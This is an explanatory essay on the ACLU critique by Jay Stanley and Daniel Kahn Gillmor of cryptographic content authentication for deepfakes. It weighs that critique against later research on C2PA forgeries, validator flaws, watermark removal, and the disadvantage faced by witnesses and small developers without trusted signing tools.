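# Jay Stanley on deepfakes and whether content authentication can solve them

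## What Stanley and Gillmor argued, and how signed media works

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. Technology companies have proposed several ways to tell deepfakes from genuine media. In the most prominent one, cameras and editing programs attach a cryptographic signature to each file so that viewers can check where it came from and what has happened to it since. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst, and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a senior staff technologist, work in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation. They call such schemes "content authentication" and argued against them in an essay published on 24 December 2024, *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Stanley and Gillmor (2024) doubt that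 content authentication would work and fear it would harm free expression if it became standard. They think people will go on judging images by their social context, and that money spent on public education would do more good.

A slightly shorter version went out to newspapers six days later as Creators' *Attempts at a Technological Solution To Disinformation* (2024). It keeps every main argument but drops a few of the sharper lines, including a remark that only users of Microsoft or Adobe products would get the badge of an authentic journalist.

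Stanley and Gillmor's essay was prompted by a report on AI from a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) record in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* that the task force, co-chaired by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, released the report on 17 December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations over 253 pages. Its chapter on content authenticity did not endorse signing as the answer. According to the magazine Government Technology, the task force found that no single technical solution exists and recommended a risk-based approach, with tools for victims of harmful fakes. The news site MeriTalk adds that the task force thought technical literacy important but insufficient alone, which makes it less confident in education than Stanley and Gillmor. The ACLU's official response, by its senior policy counsel Cody Venzke, praised the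 task force as "appropriately cautious" on deepfakes. The essay criticises the system that the companies were promoting more than it does Congress.

Stanley had worked on the trustworthiness of video for years, mostly police video. In a white paper on body cameras, Stanley (2013) proposed a policy for police departments. In the March 2015 revision, he called for systems that prevent tampering with footage and log every access in records nobody can change. Stanley (2018), in *Abuses Show Police Departments Need to Take Cameras, Not Just Video*, examined the case of Mary Hawkes, a 19-year-old whom an Albuquerque officer shot dead in 2014. Five officers wearing cameras were, or should have been, in a position to film the shooting, but her family's lawyer received no clear recording from any of them. One officer's camera should have kept the 30 seconds before he pressed record, but the department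 produced only 10. Software from the camera's maker also let officers choose which videos to upload. Eight months after that article, in Axios' *A certificate of authenticity against deepfakes* (2019), he predicted that a highly controversial police video would appear and that it would take people ten minutes to start asking whether someone had manipulated it.

Stanley's support for tamper-proof police footage is consistent with his opposition to tamper-evident media in general, because the burden falls on different people. A police department owns its cameras, controls the files and has a motive to lose some of them, so strict technical controls restrict the stronger party. A general scheme would put the burden of proof on anyone who films anything, including people filming the police.

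### Why they set detection aside

The older approach to fakes is to look for traces of forgery in the file itself. Detection software measures, for example, breaks in brightness or tone between neighbouring pixels that a camera would be unlikely to produce. Stanley and Gillmor object that a tool that can find such features can probably also help erase them. A forger can run a fake through the detector, alter it, run it again and keep the changes that lower its score. A forger with a copy of the detector can automate this process and train an image generator to evade it. This creates an arms race in which viewers cannot know, at any given moment, whether forgery or detection is ahead.

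The argument is weaker when the forger has no access to the detector, and many forgers are careless. But later events have mostly supported the essay's argument. Hany Farid, a professor who has built detection tools, said in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade his own tools, as Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported. Supporters of signing hold much the same view of detection, which is why both sides turn to cryptography. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2025), in guidance written with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, calls detection a cat and mouse game. It still expects detection to be necessary, because some people who make or share media will never disclose where it came from.

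### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a file and a secret signing key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In practice, the computer first reduces the file to a hash, a fixed-length number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then uses the signing key to calculate the signature from the hash.

A toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, shows how a person can check a signature without being able to make one. In this example, the public key is the two numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of a video is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A viewer who knows only the public numbers raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature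 is valid. If somebody altered the video so that its hash became 5, the viewer's calculation would still give 4, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Anyone can work out the secret key here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real keys replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in any practical time.

Stanley and Gillmor accept that a valid signature gives "ironclad mathematical certainty" that the maker's key signed the file and that not one bit has changed since. The signature does not prove who was using the key or what was in front of the lens.

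### One video, from the street to the viewer

The essay follows one video through such a system. A bystander films a police officer using force. When the recording ends, the camera signs the file with a secret key that the manufacturer embedded in its chips. Before posting the video, the bystander uses an editing program to remove a part that would reveal who was filming.

Editing changes the file, so the camera's signature no longer matches it. The editing program must then list the edits, embed the list in the file and sign the new version with a key belonging to the program's maker. Someone who finds the video online can use the two makers' public keys to check that it came from a camera and that only the listed edits have changed it.

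The viewer relies mostly on the second signature, having never seen the original to compare with the edited version. To believe that the listed edits were the only ones made, the viewer has to trust that the editing program recorded them accurately and that its maker kept the key secret. Each further program in the chain adds another company the viewer has to trust.

The system Stanley and Gillmor describe closely resembles that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), though they do not name a particular standard. The coalition began in 2021 by bringing together an initiative led by Adobe and another led by Microsoft and the BBC. By January 2025 it had more than 200 members, according to the NSA guidance, and its steering committee included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony. It publishes a free technical specification, also called C2PA, for signed records called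 Content Credentials. The four agencies reported at the time that the specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144.

The camera in the example writes what C2PA calls a manifest. This is a set of statements about the file, such as which device recorded it and when, and a hash that ties them to that video alone. The camera signs the manifest. The editing program later adds its own manifest, which lists the edits and refers back to the camera's. Each signature comes with a certificate, an electronic document in which an issuer vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or person.

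A program called a validator checks the file for the viewer. It recalculates the hash to see whether the file still matches the manifest, and it tests the signature against the public key in the certificate. Then it checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list, the list of issuers whose certificates validators accept. If a file passes the first two tests but fails the last, the viewer learns that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but no recognised authority has vouched for who signed it. Stanley and Gillmor imagine an image editor that "a creative kid wrote at home". Without a certificate from a listed issuer, its output would fail the last test in this way.

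They also mention storing signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can rewrite. Some early schemes worked that way. Amber Video, the startup Axios described in 2019, wanted body cameras to upload hashes to a blockchain continuously while recording. The ledger helps prove that a file existed by a certain date. A C2PA manifest does not need a blockchain, because its validity depends on the signature and the certificate, and it is normally stored inside the file.

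Because the manifest travels inside the file, anyone can delete it, and a website may do so by accident when it compresses an upload. The agencies therefore favour what they call Durable Content Credentials. The publisher adds a watermark, a signal hidden in the image or sound, and stores a fingerprint of the content in a database. If the manifest goes missing, software can use either one to find it again.

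### Marking the fakes instead

Another proposal is to mark AI output instead of certifying photos in the camera. The makers of AI tools would sign, register or watermark whatever their tools produce, so that people could look up whether a picture came from an AI. Stanley and Gillmor think this is no better. A forger can strip the signature or change the picture enough to lose the watermark. People can still make fakes by hand in Photoshop, and more and more of them will be able to run their own AI models that don't mark their output. Stanley and Gillmor also think it is unclear how anyone could force every large company to take part.

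The law has since changed on that last point. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and the four agencies gave August 2026 as the date for that requirement. That month, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the AI company Anthropic had decided to watermark its model's text to comply. A language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random. The watermark biases those picks very slightly, and someone who knows the pattern can detect the bias in a long enough passage. Masnick dislikes the rule and expects its burdens to fall on people who use the tools properly. His account suggests that a legislature can make a large company comply. The stronger half of the objection concerned forgers with private models, and his account gives no reason to think the same law will reach them.

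A missing mark also causes a different problem in each scheme. If AI companies mark their output, an unmarked fake passes for a photograph, which helps the forger. Signing by cameras instead makes unsigned video look doubtful, which may hurt an honest witness with an old phone. C2PA overlaps with both schemes, since a manifest can also record that a generative model made the image.

### What supporters claim for it

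The four agencies want Content Credentials adopted widely, but they write that the metadata alone does not allow a viewer to decide whether something is "true". The metadata contains claims about a file, verifiably signed by whoever makes them, and the agencies compare it to the nutrition label on food. It gives the file's provenance, meaning its recorded origin and editing history. That provenance can be flawless even if the scene was staged, as long as it was filmed with a good camera and never edited.

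Stanley and Gillmor insist that no provenance mechanism will solve disinformation and that authenticated footage can still mislead through framing and selection. The Hawkes case is a fair illustration, because a signature can reveal that someone altered a video but cannot help when nobody uploaded the video. The agencies concede the general point, which takes away some of the force of the essay's criticism. They say that Content Credentials will not solve the problem by themselves, and they recommend them alongside detection, education and law.

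Supporters of signing argue that it is still useful to know who vouches for a file. If a public figure signs everything she releases, an unsigned clip of her becomes harder to pass off as real. Investigators could photograph a crime scene with cameras that sign images at the sensor. Signed originals would also help against the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. Supporters could cite Stanley's own prediction from 2019 that people will question a video of police violence within ten minutes, since whoever filmed it would want some proof that the file is unaltered.

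Supporters also say that signing is voluntary and that a missing credential should not in itself make people trust a file less, since its maker may have wanted privacy or lacked the equipment. But the agencies caution that once Content Credentials are common, the public may come to treat media without them as suspect. Stanley and Gillmor fear the same outcome, so the disagreement is largely over how likely it is and whether anyone can prevent it.

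### The claims to test

The essay makes three main claims. First, the schemes can be fooled. A forger might, for example, extract a camera's secret key or use a signing camera to film a fake on a good screen. Second, the schemes favour the powerful, because large companies would decide whose signature counts and people without the right devices would find their evidence dismissed. Third, the real remedy is for people to judge sources and to be taught to judge them better.

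The first two harms are slightly in tension. If signatures turn out to be easy to fake and the public knows it, a missing signature should hurt an honest witness very little. Both harms can occur together only if a determined forger can beat the system but editors, courts and ordinary viewers still trust it enough to hold a missing signature against people. This is quite possible, but it depends on how people interpret the labels as well as on how secure the cryptography is.

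## Can a false image be given a valid signature?

Stanley and Gillmor list five ways to get a false image past a signing system. A forger could feed the camera's sensors false data, such as fake GPS signals that give the wrong location. A forger could also extract the camera's secret key and sign anything with it, or get an editing program to sign something the program's maker never intended. Exploiting the "analog hole" takes only a good monitor, on which the forger plays a fake and films it with a signing camera. Finally, companies make mistakes when building these systems, and people misread what a signature means.

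The essay gave no case of any of these happening to a signing camera. There are now several, most caused by mistakes in how companies designed or built the system.

### A Nikon camera signs an AI image

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. On 4 September, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in one of the camera's shooting modes. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack first got a valid signature onto a photo from a camera that had no certificate. He then got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen displaying it.

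Nikon suspended the service and announced later that month that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. But a camera that already held a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, and the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his images failed validation, as they should have.

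The second gap stayed open for months. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and shows that an Adobe validator still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid in spring 2026. Another validator reported the same signature as invalid, and neither showed the user that there had been a revocation. The paper gives the delay as "over six months", but it is dated 23 April, less than six months after the revocation.

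The slow clean-up matters more than the original bug, because every signing system will have bugs and its operators are supposed to recover from them through revocation.

### What C2PA promises, and whether it delivers

Golaszewski and colleagues are mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the NSA, which had recommended Content Credentials a year earlier. They describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It includes a formal analysis, in which they expressed the system's protocols in logic and looked for ways an attacker could break them.

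They find only two security promises in the specification. A validator should detect tampering with the manifest, and it should detect changes to the file outside certain parts that the signer may leave unprotected. The researchers add three goals that they think any such system needs:

- The camera and the validator should agree on when the file was signed.
- Two approved validators with the same trust list should give the same answer about the same file.
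- A validator should detect a change anywhere in the file, including its other metadata.

The researchers conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals. It fails the two that it claims for itself mainly because the specification makes revocation checks optional, partly to protect privacy. A forger can therefore keep using a key that is publicly known to be compromised to sign manifests that approved validators accept. This failure is arguably narrower than it sounds, because a validator will still catch most tampering if nobody has misused the key, and the researchers call the underlying cryptography "battle tested".

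The other failures can happen without a compromised key. An outside service can add a trusted timestamp to a signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to it. The researchers replaced one timestamp with another, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. The date can matter as much as the picture, because people often pass off old footage as new.

They also changed the location of a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had placed the GPS coordinates in what C2PA calls an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash does not cover. Exclusion ranges let people remove private details later, but they also let someone write in a false location, which an approved validator displayed without flagging an error. The essay's statement that changing a single bit invalidates the signature is true when the signature covers the whole file, but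 C2PA signatures do not always do so. The forgery in the essay's GPS example also looks harder than necessary, because a forger who can edit the coordinates afterwards does not need to fool the sensor.

Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

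C2PA runs a programme to certify that products follow its rules, but Golaszewski and colleagues report that the programme relies largely on what companies say about their own products and does not examine their code. Some of the researchers' suggestions made it into the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026. Version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

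### Phones, and the key that never left the chip

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that carries a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, as if it were an unedited photograph. The app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. YouTube labelled a second forgery, a video, as "captured with a camera" until Google apparently removed the label.

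Stanley expected forgers to extract the signing key, but Buchanan did not need to remove it from the Pixel's separate security chip. Someone who gains full control of the phone can have the chip sign whatever they like, even if it did not come from the camera.

Google tries to prevent this with attestation, a check that the phone is running its maker's unmodified software. An owner who unlocks the phone in the ordinary way fails the check and gets no signing key, but someone who takes control through a security flaw can pass because the phone started up with genuine software.

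Seven months earlier, in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) had called secure signing "relatively tractable" on mobile devices. They reasoned that Android and iOS can recognise a phone whose owner has taken full control, and can protect the signing program from that owner. Buchanan's forgery shows that neither protection is reliable on Android. Secure signing may still be more tractable on phones than on PCs, since the owner of a PC can usually alter any program on it without needing a security flaw.

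Buchanan goes further and concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way nobody can realistically patch, because cheap attacks on the hardware work whatever software the phone runs. That may be too strong, since one such attack stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update, so manufacturers can at least make these attacks harder.

### Apple's sensor and the analog hole

Apple has since moved signing into the camera sensor with Reference Image, a feature announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Each sensor generates its own key in the factory. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the sensor signs the raw image, together with the earliest time it could have been taken, before the data leaves the hardware. Apple's servers later check that the sensor belongs to that phone, process the image and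 add Apple's own signature. Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures if they stop looking like the output of a real Apple sensor.

This should block the kind of forgery that worked on the Pixel, because the sensor signs the picture before the phone's software can swap it. It also avoids the location problem, since the system does not rely on location. Gregory, who has spent more than a decade asking for such features on behalf of human rights groups, considers it the most reliable capture method so far.

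Apple's design does not close the analog hole. Apple Security Research guarantees "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and a photograph of a screen fits that description. Developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a private AI model over the raw sensor data to look for fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the model checks for photographed screens. Specialist camera apps have checked for photographed screens for some time.

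If Apple does the same, the system will depend on software that spots traces of a fake. The arms race between forgers and this kind of software is what led people to cryptography. Detection may be easier here, since a forger has to get the fake past a lens as well as the software, but no mathematical proof will guarantee that it works.

### The defenders' reply: several layers

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Young and colleagues give the fullest answer to these problems. They accept that manifests, watermarks and fingerprints each fail alone, and propose linking them, much as the four agencies do with Durable Content Credentials.

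The team listed 60 combinations of results that the three checks could produce, allowing for attacks and errors. Twenty give high confidence, either because the file carries a valid manifest that matches it or because its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The other 40 give low confidence or none. The team suggests that public validators consider hiding these results, though they can still be useful to forensic investigators.

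Most files have never had a manifest, and the team expects them to yield no result until many more tools sign their output, so 20 out of 60 does not mean a third of files. The match also has to be exact. If a platform compresses a photo, the watermark may survive, but the hash will no longer match and the result drops to low confidence.

A more serious limit is that the 60 combinations assume someone created and signed the file in a secure data centre. That assumption fits an AI company labelling its own output, but not the essay's bystander with a phone. For ordinary offline cameras, the team says high confidence is not feasible without secure hardware inside the device, and the Pixel had such hardware.

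Since version 2.3, C2PA has addressed such devices by letting a signing certificate reflect how well protected the camera or program is, so that a validator could warn people about a weak one. This should help with careless manufacturers, but it would not have helped with Buchanan's image, which came from an app with the top rating.

An image's watermark and its signed manifest can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, took 500 AI images with an invisible watermark and signed them with manifests that mentioned only human editing. Both checks passed, since the watermark correctly identified the image as AI-made and the manifest was correctly signed but left out the AI. This is close to Stanley's fear about editing tools, except that nobody had to trick the tool, because C2PA's *Content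 Credentials* specification does not require a signer to disclose that AI made the image. The specification is meant to establish that statements are well formed, attached to the right file and untampered with, not to judge whether they are "good" or "bad".

The researchers used certificates they had issued to themselves, so a validator with a trust list should have flagged the signer as unknown. They also demonstrated an easy fix, a program that compares the manifest with the watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. But it can only expose a fake that still has its watermark.

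### Making real images look fake

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal attacks," which make a fake look authentic or an authentic image look fake. In one example, someone uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a genuine news photo. The tool truthfully records that AI edited the image. A crude validator then labels the whole photo as AI, and anyone the photo embarrasses can dismiss it. The team's remedy is to show viewers the original and mark the changed area, so they can see how little the edit matters.

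A tool can also mislabel an image without any attacker being involved. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's AI detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. An error like this could harm a witness more than having no label at all.

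### Do the makers and platforms take part?

The essay doubted that marking AI output would work any better than certifying photographs, and it was right about removal. C2PA concedes in its security guidance that it does not protect against someone deleting a manifest. Watermarks are harder to remove, but Young and colleagues report that novices can easily remove visible ones and that skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. They cite research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, though they add that watermarks generally survive ordinary editing.

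Open models are just as hard to deal with. Young and colleagues say that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these marks, and they rely on detectors as the main defence against it. The EU's AI Act covers free and open-source image generators, but Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that its marking rules apply to finished systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the developers of the underlying models. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may never use a system that the rules cover.

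When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 8% put a visible label on deepfakes. The researchers point out that companies have a reason not to mark images, since customers often want images with no sign of AI. These figures date from before the EU's rules took effect in August 2026, so they describe what companies did voluntarily, and adoption may well have risen since.

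The evidence on platforms is thinner. Young and colleagues report that some social media sites remove manifests during upload and that platforms display provenance in "vastly different" ways. However, Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google's messaging app on Android now shows Content Credentials to users who open a file's information page. From January 2027, a California law is due to require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible and to let users inspect it.

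### What a valid signature is worth

A casual faker usually doesn't need a signature, because an unsigned fake does not stand out as long as most genuine media is also unsigned. A faker who wants one can try filming a screen, but the result may look like a filmed screen. A better option existed in August 2026, when ready-made software could take over fully updated Pixel phones. Google can patch the flaws such software exploits, but Buchanan says new ones are appearing faster than the company can ship fixes, partly because AI helps people find them.

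Governments and the companies that break into phones for them can collect unpublished flaws and save them for an important forgery. Young and colleagues expect such attackers to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints alike, even when all three are well built. These attackers also gain the most from a fake that a newspaper or court would accept, so signatures are least reliable where the stakes are highest. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

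A valid signature still shows that someone able to use a recognised key signed the file. But under the current C2PA standard, it authenticates only the protected parts of the file and is weak evidence of when and where someone took the picture. Stanley and Gillmor were right that a locked-down system can fail against a dedicated adversary, but this doesn't make signing useless. Faking a camera's signature still takes far more effort than deleting a label, and Young and colleagues argue that signing the original is the only trustworthy protection for someone whose real photo is called a fake. Each published forgery weakens that protection, because anyone caught on camera can now point to the Pixel case and say that the signature is fake too.

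## Would authentication favour large institutions over ordinary people?

Signing could harm honest people even if nobody ever forged a signature. Stanley and Gillmor warn that it may create a "technically-enforced oligopoly on journalistic media", in which people trust only what a few companies' tools have signed. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Credentials become common, and people come to expect them.
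2. People then distrust images and videos that have none.
3. The credentials people trust come mainly through the devices and software of large companies.
4. People who lack those tools therefore struggle to get anyone to believe them.

In one of the essay's three cases, a newspaper editor receives a video signed by a young programmer's home-made editing program. The editor cannot tell whether the programmer will sign only authentic media and keep the key secret, so the newspaper ends up trusting only the big vendors. In another, a witness in a developing country or a poor American neighbourhood films officials abusing someone, but the phone is too old to sign the video and viewers dismiss it.

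The last case is about privacy. Someone who has filmed police brutality may want to hear the police account before releasing the video, to see whether they lie. If the only trusted editing programs run on a company's cloud, the police could ask the company for the footage before giving their account.

### What a missing credential is worth

An invented example shows how the harm to the witness could arise. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine videos and 1,000 fakes, and that 5% of the genuine videos and one of the fakes carry a credential. That leaves 950 genuine videos and 999 fakes without one. A video without a credential is still about 49% likely to be genuine (950 out of 1,949), barely below the 50% the viewer started with.

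If 95% of genuine videos carry a credential, only 50 lack one, against the same 999 fakes, and the chance that an unsigned video is genuine drops to about 5%. The table adds a middle case and shows what happens if the viewer starts out 99% sure that the video is genuine.

| Genuine videos with a credential | Chance an unsigned video is genuine, from even odds | The same, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
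| 5% | 49% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% |

The harm grows as more people adopt the scheme, and it does not depend on prejudice or confusion. Supporters advise people not to trust a file less because it lacks a credential, which is sound while few people sign their videos. Once 95% do, following that advice would mean ignoring real evidence, but that evidence would count against 50 honest people, including the witness with the old phone.

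The last column shows how much depends on what else the viewer knows, and the witness's phone is another example. If a viewer knows the phone could not have signed anything, the missing credential is not evidence either way, and the odds return to about even. But a forger can also claim to own an old phone, so the witness needs someone to back up the claim, such as a local reporter who knows them.

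### How common credentials are, and what the law will change

Credentials are still rare. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute figure that fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry C2PA data. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo by default, but Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only those made or edited with generative AI.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a missing manifest is no evidence either way, because most upload routes also strip manifests. This failure accidentally protects the witness, because an unsigned video looks like any other as long as platforms strip the credentials from everybody's videos.

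California's AI Transparency Act will remove some of that protection in January 2027, when its duties for large platforms begin. According to Young and colleagues, manufacturers must offer users the option of recording provenance on cameras, phones and sound recorders produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Older phones without the option will remain in use for years. Users may leave the feature off, but doing so could put them at a greater disadvantage once most other people have it on.

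By contrast, the European Union's marking rules apply to AI companies and do not require photographers to prove anything. The law firm Marks & Clerk notes that the rules came into force at the beginning of August 2026. If such marking worked well, an unmarked video would look more genuine, which would help the witness.

Neither law requires C2PA, as Shanley (2026) points out in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, but both pressure companies to adopt something like it. Shanley writes for DigiCert, which sells signing services.

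The ACLU also objects that mandatory labels compel speech, since the state makes people attach a statement to what they publish, WIRED reported in July 2024. The objection seems weak against California's rule for cameras, which leaves the choice to the user. It has more force against another part of the same law, which requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in everything their systems generate, whether or not the user wants one.

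### Would people distrust unsigned media?

Microsoft's own researchers think it might. Young and colleagues write that as people encounter provenance more often, they "may grow increasingly skeptical" of content without it. They give an example of the kind Stanley's essay raises, a citizen who records human rights abuses without access to formal provenance tools. Viewers might then need context or forensic analysis to judge the recording.

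The researchers suggest that if this scepticism develops, public validators might start to display a notice on files whose provenance they cannot establish. This notice would be accurate and might remind people that the check was inconclusive. But it would also appear on the witness's video, and it would be close to the "untrusted" flag that Stanley and Gillmor predict.

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, had raised the same concern ten months earlier. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) describes a future in which people trust one journalist's image and reject another's because the second journalist could not use the right tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata. Platforms might demand provenance details that endanger the people filming, who would then have to risk their safety for their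 footage to be seen.

WITNESS considers universal adoption impossible, so it does not see it as a solution to this problem. Older recordings, for example, were made without credentials. It wants courts to develop ways of weighing evidence with and without credentials, and platforms to treat people fairly when they cannot or will not add provenance information.

These are predictions by people who know the technology well, but neither Microsoft's researchers nor WITNESS tested how viewers respond to a missing credential. Most viewers might not notice. Wondrasek writes that few people look at Content Credentials even where platforms display them, and people who never check for credentials won't distrust someone's content for lacking them.

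Distrust is therefore more likely to start with people who check files for a living, such as newspaper editors, court experts and platform moderators. This may be worse for the witness than losing the trust of casual viewers, because these professionals decide whether a video reaches the public or a jury.

Software could have a similar effect. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 study by the US research group World Privacy Forum, describes how a camera or editing program without C2PA breaks the chain of provenance. The system then treats the break as a sign of possibly untrusted alterations. A platform that ranked posts by such signals could push unsigned videos down without any viewer having judged them.

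### Can the young programmer get a trusted signature?

Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask for a place on an interim trust list, according to *Getting a signing certificate*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. A new product now has to pass the coalition's conformance programme before an issuer on the official list can give it a certificate.

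The programmer can still use the standard without paying a licence fee or joining the coalition, as C2PA's *FAQs* explain. But for validators to recognise the program's signatures, the programmer must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit documents and diagrams explaining how the program creates and stores its keys and how it prevents misuse.

The certificate issuer then makes its own checks. One approved issuer, SSL.com, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it verifies an applicant's business registration and legal standing. The programmer must then keep up with changes to the standard. Shanley calls the process "closer to product certification than open-source participation".

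Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Issuers set their own prices, but SSL.com now offers approved products a free one-year certificate at the lower of C2PA's two security levels. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove, who runs SSL.com, worries that enterprise prices would produce a standard "that only enterprises can fully participate in". Grove wants the free certificate to reach even someone building a camera app in a spare room, who sounds much like the creative kid in Stanley's essay. Grove has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but the free certificate is a real concession to small developers.

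Stanley and Gillmor exaggerate when they write that only Microsoft or Adobe users would get the badge, because a small company with a careful engineer can probably get one too. But a teenager with no registered business probably can't, at least from SSL.com, however good their program is.

These hurdles exist because developers may fail to keep signing secure. The essay itself asks how anyone could know that the kid will protect the signing key, and the forgeries on Nikon and Google devices show that even large companies can fail to control what their products sign. C2PA's checks may be too light, since they rely largely on companies' own statements, as Golaszewski and colleagues complained. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) records that the programme started this way because audits would have been complicated and slow. Independent audits would address the complaint, but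 someone would have to pay for them, and small developers could least afford to.

Getting a certificate may not be enough either, because Young and colleagues expect platforms to differ in how they treat its security level. Some may choose not to show credentials with a low level, so their users would never see the programmer's signature even though it was valid.

The programmer could also avoid most of this work by using a signing service such as DigiCert's, which takes a file over the internet and returns it with a signed credential. The home-made editor then relies on a large company's standing, and every file that needs a signature has to pass through that company's servers.

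### Who runs the system

Any certificate issuer that meets C2PA's published policy can apply to join the trust list, whether or not it is a C2PA member, so "oligopoly" is a poor description of the market for certificates. The word fits the coalition's leadership better. C2PA's *Membership* page lists eleven members of the steering committee, which approves the final specifications, and most are large technology or media companies. Recent lists also include TikTok, the advertising group Publicis and the authentication company Truepic. The World Privacy Forum reports a fee of $27,000 for Adobe's seat. Most of these companies could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a community newsroom.

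News organisations have their own list of verified publishers, maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first to join, and the council is working to add many others. The list lets viewers confirm that a clip comes from the BBC, which is useful when forgers imitate its logo. It does not help a bystander with a video unless a publisher on the list takes up the video.

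Civil-society groups have built tools for people in that position. Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA* describes ProofMode, which the project has developed with WITNESS and the design group Okthanks since 2013. ProofMode includes a phone camera app that attaches C2PA records to pictures.

n8fr8 (2026) posted on GitHub an AI-written analysis of the validation report for a test photo signed in May 2025 with ProofMode, a free tool. All the hashes matched, and a recognised time-stamping service had confirmed when the app signed the photo. The validator still marked the signer as untrusted, because ProofMode had issued the certificate itself. The photo came from a beta version and predates the conformance programme, so the result is weak evidence of ProofMode's current status. But it shows that a file can be intact, dated and signed with a free tool and still get a warning because no listed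 issuer has vouched for the signer.

A different design would not necessarily remove the imbalance. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes another provenance system that limits how much of the checking any one owner can control. The paper concedes that in legal settings, media from participating manufacturers' devices would still carry a verification that other media, such as video from a witness's older phone, would lack.

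### Who could see the footage

A bystander who films the police can use C2PA without a cloud service. Its FAQs explain that a camera can sign files offline with a key stored on the device, so the bystander could wait for the police statement without sending the video to anyone.

But signing is safest in a data centre. Young and colleagues accept that online services will be neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations, and they want secure offline signing to be widely available, including where internet access is unreliable. Until it is, the people with the best reason to avoid the cloud may have to accept a weaker credential. Stanley and Gillmor's fear is justified to that extent, though it concerns how companies build and rank their products more than the standard itself.

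A credential can also reveal who made a video. C2PA removed references to identified people from its core standard in January 2024, and its certificates identify the signing program instead of the person using it. A month later, a separate group began work on an extension for creators who want their names attached. According to the World Privacy Forum, that extension can use driving licences, professional credentials and social media accounts.

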